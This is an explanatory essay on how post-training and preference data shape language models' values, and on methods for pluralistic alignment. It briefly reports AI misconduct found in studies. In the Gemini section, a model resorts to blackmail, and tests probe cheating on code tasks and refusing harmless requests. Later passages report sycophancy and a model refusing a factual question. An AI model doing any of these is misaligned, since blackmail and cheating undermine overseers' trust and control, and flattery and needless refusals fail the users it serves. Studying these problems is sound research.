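Ready-made reward models may differ in their training data as well as their starting models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical preference pairs and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the beginning, narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Largely overcoming it took about 100,000 pairs. They also added a reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did. It still differed from the other two after the largest run, which used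 106,000 pairs.

Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly in their values after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

The 100,000 figure comes from models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, one-word answers and a single contrast in values, so it is not a general threshold. The number of pairs probably matters less than how many of them concern the values in question. Few people ask an assistant to choose between freedom and love, so most pairs would do little to change a reward model's initial ranking of the two.

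In the standard recipe, a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same language model, so that model's preferences can enter the result twice. For example, a starting policy might be twice as likely to praise freedom as love, and the reward model might have inherited a tendency to score freedom 0.2 higher, even though no annotator compared the two. If β is 0.1, that difference in reward multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the trained model favours freedom by about 15 to 1.

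Christian and colleagues did not train a policy with their reward models, so they could not measure how much of the difference would reach an assistant's users. The transfer can fail, as it did with the country ranking from Starling's reward model.

### Gemini with and without its later training

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar comparison on much larger commercial models and published it in 2026 as an informal research update. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only Gemini's usual SFT, and compared them with the released models, which had also gone through all the later training.

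The tests measured how often the models made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, seemed to detect that they were being tested, refused harmless requests, complied with harmful ones, or cheated on a programming task. The team also looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The team described the SFT-only and released models as "remarkably similar" across these tests.

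The team had not expected this result and did not want to extend it to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. The tests also covered safety, not opinions about politics or religion, and they did not separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. The result still suggests that SFT has a lasting influence in larger models too.

A follow-up from the same Google DeepMind team tried to separate the two. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on a fixed set of prompts, and varied which model wrote the responses. Two odd traits of Gemini, doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely depended on which model wrote the responses. A third, expressing distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, depended more on the prompts and the pretrained model.

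Removing the examples most closely related to the first two traits hardly reduced those traits, but replacing the responses in those examples with another model's did reduce them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* also reports that models pick up a teacher's value preferences from training data that contains no explicit opinion questions. The Gemini results are preliminary, but they fit the idea that a trait fades when training supplies an alternative, and that leaving the trait out of the data is not enough.

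### Responses that annotators never see

A small value gap is likely in preference datasets beyond these two, because the responses that annotators compare usually come from language models. If those models all lean the same way, their responses won't differ in ways that lead annotators with different values to choose differently.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a response that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers only secular responses, a religious annotator and an atheist may both choose the warmest one, and their recorded choices would then be identical even though they wanted different things.

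Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to measure how much preferences vary. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and professional translators put them into the local languages. For each prompt, people chose among four responses. Two were at opposite ends of a dimension of values, one was balanced, and one was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B.

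Most of the prompts concerned the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores, excluding choices of Llama's default. In every country, most people's averages lay near the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the map's four corners.

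The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and used GPT-4o to place the responses on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models scored in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored in the region the models covered, even counting everyone who was more secular and self-expressive than any model. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented responses.

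Part of the spread among people is probably chance. Each person saw 20 prompts, so each average is based on about seven choices if the prompts divided evenly between the two dimensions. Random choices alone would produce averages with a standard deviation of about 0.15. But chance cannot explain why people centred on balanced responses while the models clustered in one corner.

This lean limits what a preference dataset can record. When a model wrote four independent responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional response, 15% would mean that about one response in 25 was traditional, and a developer would need 74 samples for a 95% chance of getting one. Annotators usually see at most four. Making the sampling more random did not reliably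 help either, because it varies the wording more than the values.

### Asking for different responses

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They ask one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without specifying which values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%. The models could already write these responses but rarely did so by default.

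The researchers then tested whether the wider choice made values easier to learn. They used the prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the original responses from PRISM's 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3 70B. An AI judge labelled each set four times, each time preferring the response closer to one end of one of the two dimensions. The researchers used the labels to adapt two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with SFT, DPO, GRPO and a prompt containing ten examples.

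With independently sampled responses, none of the methods steered the models effectively, even when the responses came from 21 models. With negatively correlated responses, the models trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO beat their originals on the chosen value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from close to 50%. The improvement also applied to secular and self-expressive values, which the models already favoured, so a developer needs contrasting responses to strengthen a preference as well as to reverse it.

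The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the comparison between datasets is fair. The true size of the gains is uncertain, though, because the judge matched hand labels on only 86% of pairs for one dimension and 78% for the other. The judge also applied a single value consistently, which no mixed group of annotators would do.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 human comparisons. Its 3,603 annotators came from the same five countries and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. At the start of each conversation, they chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response from Llama. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

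The dataset identifies which choices came from the same person, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree instead of inferring it from different conversations. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing. These explanations can help show whether someone chose a response because it offered faith rather than secular comfort or because it was shorter.

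### Weak data or weak methods?

One possible reading of these results is that preference training can change values, but the usual data lack the information it needs to do so. The Community Alignment experiments are the best evidence for this because they changed the responses while keeping the prompts, judge and training methods the same. DPO's large effect with Bhatia and colleagues' constructed pairs also supports this reading.

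This reading is largely right for DPO, but the starting model still matters because, in the standard recipe, it writes most of the responses that annotators compare. If it never produces a religious answer, the data can't record a preference for one, whoever the annotators are. In that case, the data is weak partly because of the starting model.

Better responses also don't help when annotators divide evenly. If half of them prefer the religious response and half the secular one, the two responses get equal rewards and the trained model keeps whatever balance it started with. Christian and colleagues' reward models had different values even though they were trained on the same preference pairs, though pairs chosen to bring out the difference might change that.

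To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the starting stance, the value gap and the training method independently. They could use SFT to create two versions of one base model, training on the same prompts with responses that differ only in stance. The same people would then judge equal numbers of pairs with small and large value gaps. The researchers would train each version once with DPO and once with PPO, tune each method separately, and compare the results at equal distances from the reference policy. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show how much comes from pretraining.

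The formula at the start of this section gives the expected result if optimisation works perfectly and the reward model adds no values of its own. Suppose one version expresses a stance 90% of the time and the other 10%, with β at 0.1. If annotators split evenly, those figures don't change. If 52% of annotators favour the stance, the versions end at 95% and 20%, and if 60% do, at 99.8% and 87%. If the versions stayed much further apart than this on pairs with a large value gap, the training method or the reward model would be at fault. If they came together as predicted on those pairs but not on ordinary ones, the data would be at fault.

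## Would a more representative group of annotators solve the problem?

A preference dataset can misrepresent people if the developer asks the wrong people, offers them responses that are too alike, or combines their answers badly. Recruiting a more representative group fixes only the first problem. The developer must still decide which population the group should represent, which can't be determined by any sampling method.

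### Representative of whom?

The broadest group that annotators could represent is everyone the system will affect. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from this group because an ideal process would consider the preferences of everyone in it. The group includes many people who never use the assistant, such as those who receive the messages it writes. But nobody has a list of everyone affected to sample from, and some, such as small children and animals, cannot answer for themselves. The paper suggests that others could speak for them.

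Users are much easier to reach. They know what they wanted from an answer and have to live with it, so they have a strong claim to decide matters that affect only themselves. But a product's current users are mostly people it already suits, so their feedback may not explain why others stay away.

The case for consulting the citizens of one country is that people should live under principles they have endorsed. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that critics in the United States already judge parole algorithms by the country's own standards of fairness. But he gives three reasons to look beyond national principles: a society may widely support practices that oppress some of its members, societies with decent but different values still come into conflict, and advanced AI may be hard to divide along borders.

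Experts have the best claim to judge questions that have a correct answer, but Gabriel asks how anyone would identify an expert on moral questions. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who disagree. He therefore looks for a fair procedure instead of the right group of people.

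A developer can also argue that it should set the rules itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rulebook for model behaviour, argues that making a model more intelligent does not determine which ethical trade-offs it should make, and that a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe" would leave those decisions to the model. Published rules let outsiders tell an error from an intended behaviour and object to either. The Model Spec has a few limits that users cannot override and a larger number of defaults that they can change.

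This arrangement makes clear who is responsible. But OpenAI's staff approve the final text, and one of the text's three stated goals is to maintain the company's licence to operate, which may not always match the public's interests.

### Reweighting and stratified recruitment

Once a developer has chosen a population, it can recruit a set number of people from each group (stratified recruitment) or give more weight to under-represented groups in an existing sample.

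In the earlier example, group 1 chose response A 70% of the time and group 2 chose it 20% of the time. With 90 annotators from group 1 and 10 from group 2, A's expected share is 65%. Giving each group half the weight corrects this to 45%, A's expected share in an evenly split population.

But half the result now depends on ten people. If each person judges the pair once, there is about a 21% chance that the weighted result will still show a majority for A. With 50 people from each group, the chance falls to about 10%. Recruiting a balanced sample is therefore better than weighting an unbalanced one afterwards, though it costs more when a group is hard to reach.

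In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, and measured how the balance between the groups affects a reward model. When the majority group had ten annotators for every one in the minority, the reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. When the groups were equal in size, accuracy fell about 5 points to 66.8% for the former majority and rose about 28 points to 70.4% for the former minority.

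Conitzer and colleagues suggest a way to represent a population without asking everyone in it. The developer would train a model to predict annotators' ratings from their personal features, then simulate the ratings of a population with the right mix of features. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic features barely improved predictions for people the model had not seen, which gives reason to doubt this approach, at least when it relies on those features.

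Better sampling of annotators also doesn't fix the other two failures. A balanced panel can't express a preference for a response it is never shown, a problem Zhang and colleagues address with negatively correlated sampling. And with a low β, a model trained on a single reward still rarely gives A, even at the corrected 45%.

### Training for the worst-off group

Group-robust training changes how the developer combines people's answers. Chakraborty and colleagues fit a separate reward *r<sub>u</sub>* for each group *u*, then look for the policy that achieves

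$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The minimum is the average reward of the worst-off group, so raising the reward of a better-off group does not improve the training objective. Gabriel gives a possible justification, based on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. People who had to choose rules for AI without knowing their own beliefs or place in society might want AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off.

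The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, so it does not need anyone's demographic details. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps. During reinforcement learning, each update favours the group that is worst off under the current policy.

How much the majority loses depends on whether a good compromise exists. Suppose response A is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, while response B is worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2. If 90% of people belong to group 1, always giving A produces an average utility of 0.9. If we ignore the penalty, the max-min policy gives each response half the time, so everyone gets 0.5 and the majority loses half its utility. The result would be the same if group 2 were only 1% of the population. But if a third response is worth 0.7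 to both groups, the policy always gives that response and the majority loses only 0.3.

In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the two groups' preferences were easy to reconcile because the majority cared only that film reviews were positive and the minority cared only that they were short. A model trained with the max-min objective learned to write short, positive reviews.

A larger experiment used Tülu 2 7B and three datasets, each with two simulated groups. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model to the original, averaged across the datasets.

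| Training | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, ten annotators to one | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

With the ten-to-one sample, training left the minority worse off than before. Balancing the sample closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between that result and the result of max-min training, and neither remedy measurably hurt the majority. But the test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate on a single dataset has a standard error of about 7 points. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results, and real people would not fall so neatly into two groups.

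Comparing the groups' rewards is also a problem, because preference pairs depend only on differences between rewards and so cannot determine where each group's scale should start. The developer has to choose the starting points, and a group whose scale starts too high may never count as worst off. The developer also chooses the number of groups, and a minority within one of them gets no protection.

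*MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. Max-min training can stop a majority from deciding everything, but it does not correct for a sample that leaves out a group or for responses that are all alike.

### Personalised and plural models

A developer can avoid some compromises by letting a model express more than one view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes models that present a range of reasonable answers in one response, models that users can steer towards a particular perspective, and models that give each answer as often as a given population does.

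Conitzer and colleagues explain how voting rules could produce a response with several views. A rule that elects several winners would pick, say, three answers that together best reflect people's preferences, and the model would list them. This suits a question about the arguments over the death penalty. It does not help when the model has to choose between actions, such as complying with a request or refusing it.

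Personalisation goes further by fitting the model to a group or an individual. In the coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues, this served the worst-off group better than a single policy did. Developers also need to combine conflicting answers less when they use separate models or settings. But people who give little feedback still get the default, and a model can't learn a user's preference for a kind of response it never offers.

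The main objection is that personalisation can entrench the views a user already holds. Suppose that, 60% of the time, a user prefers a response that agrees with them to one that challenges them. If the starting model gives both equally often and β is 0.1, the exact solution gives the first about 98% of the time. The user then rarely sees responses that challenge them, so their later feedback has little chance to correct the model.

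The 60% may not reflect a stable preference either. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising reward models to them. Otherwise, the model may turn a choice someone made on the spot into a lasting pattern.

The calculation uses an invented case, but the flattery that followed OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in 2025 makes the risk plausible. A developer can reduce the risk by personalising tone more readily than substance. Under the Model Spec, a model may adapt its tone to implicit cues, but only an explicit instruction can change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, so the user at least knows that they asked for the change.

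Personalisation also reduces privacy. Orlikowski and colleagues found annotators' identities more useful for prediction than their demographics, so the most useful information is a record of one person's choices. Someone who repeatedly prefers religious answers to questions about grief, for example, has probably revealed their faith. Max-min training also requires linking each annotator's choices, but a developer can do this with a panel of paid volunteers instead of every user.

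Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate models for separate groups may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict. A national government may also need one system for all its citizens. And when a personalised answer affects someone else, satisfying the user is not enough to make it acceptable.

### Asking the public for principles

Members of the public can also vote on principles, which an AI judge then applies to as many responses as the developer needs. This keeps the cost down because each person votes only a few dozen times.

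*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of 1,002 American adults that was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the recruitment company could not supply data on race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After at least 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, which left 275. They then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement *s* a score:

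$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score, called group-aware consensus, is the product of the estimated agreement rates in the groups. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.38. The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723, which is equivalent to about 85% agreement in both groups.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. Neither group could overrule the other, because a statement failed if fewer than about 72% of either group agreed with it. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group had no such protection.

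The score also leaves out whatever people dispute. Participants mostly agreed, but people agree more easily on general statements, such as that AI should be respectful. Gabriel makes a similar point about published codes of AI ethics, in which shared words such as "fairness" can hide disagreement about what they require.

People who know their votes will set the rules also have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which two people rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third honestly rates it 3. By reporting 0 instead, the third person lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. The median stays at 6, so a developer can prevent this tactic by using the median instead of the average.

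The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written for its Claude models. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It was also more likely to give factual answers to controversial questions. It gave evidence that the Moon landing was real when asked whether it was fake, while the other model refused to answer.

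On OpinionQA, however, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less similar to the opinions of Americans across the political spectrum, even though it was built by consulting a representative sample of Americans. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often. The lower similarity need not be a failure, since the participants had asked for an impartial assistant. Similarity to a group's opinions is therefore a poor measure of whether a model behaves as that group wants.

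The exercise asked different people about principles, but both models learned helpfulness from the same existing human comparisons. Both trained on the same harmful prompts, which the researchers had not adapted to the public's concerns. The researchers left each model to resolve conflicts between principles and had no direct measure of how well it followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow specific principles.

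### OpenAI's survey and what followed

OpenAI instead asked people to judge responses and then inferred rules from their choices. In February 2025, it reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

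Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, three of which OpenAI had generated to cover different realistic opinions. The survey design addressed the range of responses as well as the choice of participants.

GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another, which InstructGPT's annotators did 73% of the time. The model's training on human preferences may also have influenced how it applied the Model Spec.

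Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed rules, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some for the next version of the Model Spec, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they were infeasible. OpenAI also considered risks that people could not see from single responses, such as the risk that a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. Participants never voted on the final proposals, so OpenAI cannot be sure it interpreted their choices correctly.

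In March 2026, OpenAI said it was investing in collective alignment as one way to gather public feedback, but its staff still approved changes to the Model Spec. It also released a set of tests that compare its models' behaviour with the document's rules. The tests address a gap in the earlier exercise with Anthropic, since public input has little value if the model doesn't follow the resulting rules.

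The Community Alignment dataset gathers public input through the comparisons themselves. It improves both the selection of annotators and the set of responses they choose from, but developers who use it must still decide how to combine the answers.

### Should expertise outweigh representation?

Conitzer and colleagues question whether all evaluators' feedback on AI should count equally, as votes do in most elections, since some evaluators know more than others and some merely repeat what others think.

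For a factual question with two possible answers, statistics gives a precise case for unequal votes. If both answers are equally likely at the outset and people judge independently, the most accurate rule gives someone who is right with probability *p* a weight of

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A specialist who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The specialist's vote should therefore count about seven times as much.

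The same mathematics also supports consulting many people. A majority of 101 independent laypeople, each right 60% of the time, is correct about 98% of the time, more often than the lone specialist. But if a common misconception lowers each person's accuracy to 45%, the majority is correct about 16% of the time, and adding more people makes it less accurate still. A representative sample will reproduce a misconception that is common in the population.

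In DICES, the safety expert often saw a danger that most raters had missed, which is some evidence for giving experts more weight on safety. However, the expert was not necessarily right each time, because judging something unsafe means deciding how much risk to accept as well as estimating the risk.

Specialists are well placed to estimate risk, but their knowledge gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should accept. For instance, a toxicologist can judge whether an answer about mixing medicines is accurate and how likely it is to cause harm, but a wider group should decide whether adults can get that answer despite the risk. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes one way to combine the public's wishes with expert knowledge.

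An ordinary preference pair records only which response someone preferred, so it mixes the two kinds of judgement. Conitzer and colleagues describe a design that could separate them. People would rate how well each response satisfies each of several principles, and the system would learn those ratings separately from the rule for combining them. A developer could then ask specialists to rate accuracy and danger, and ask a representative sample how much each should count.
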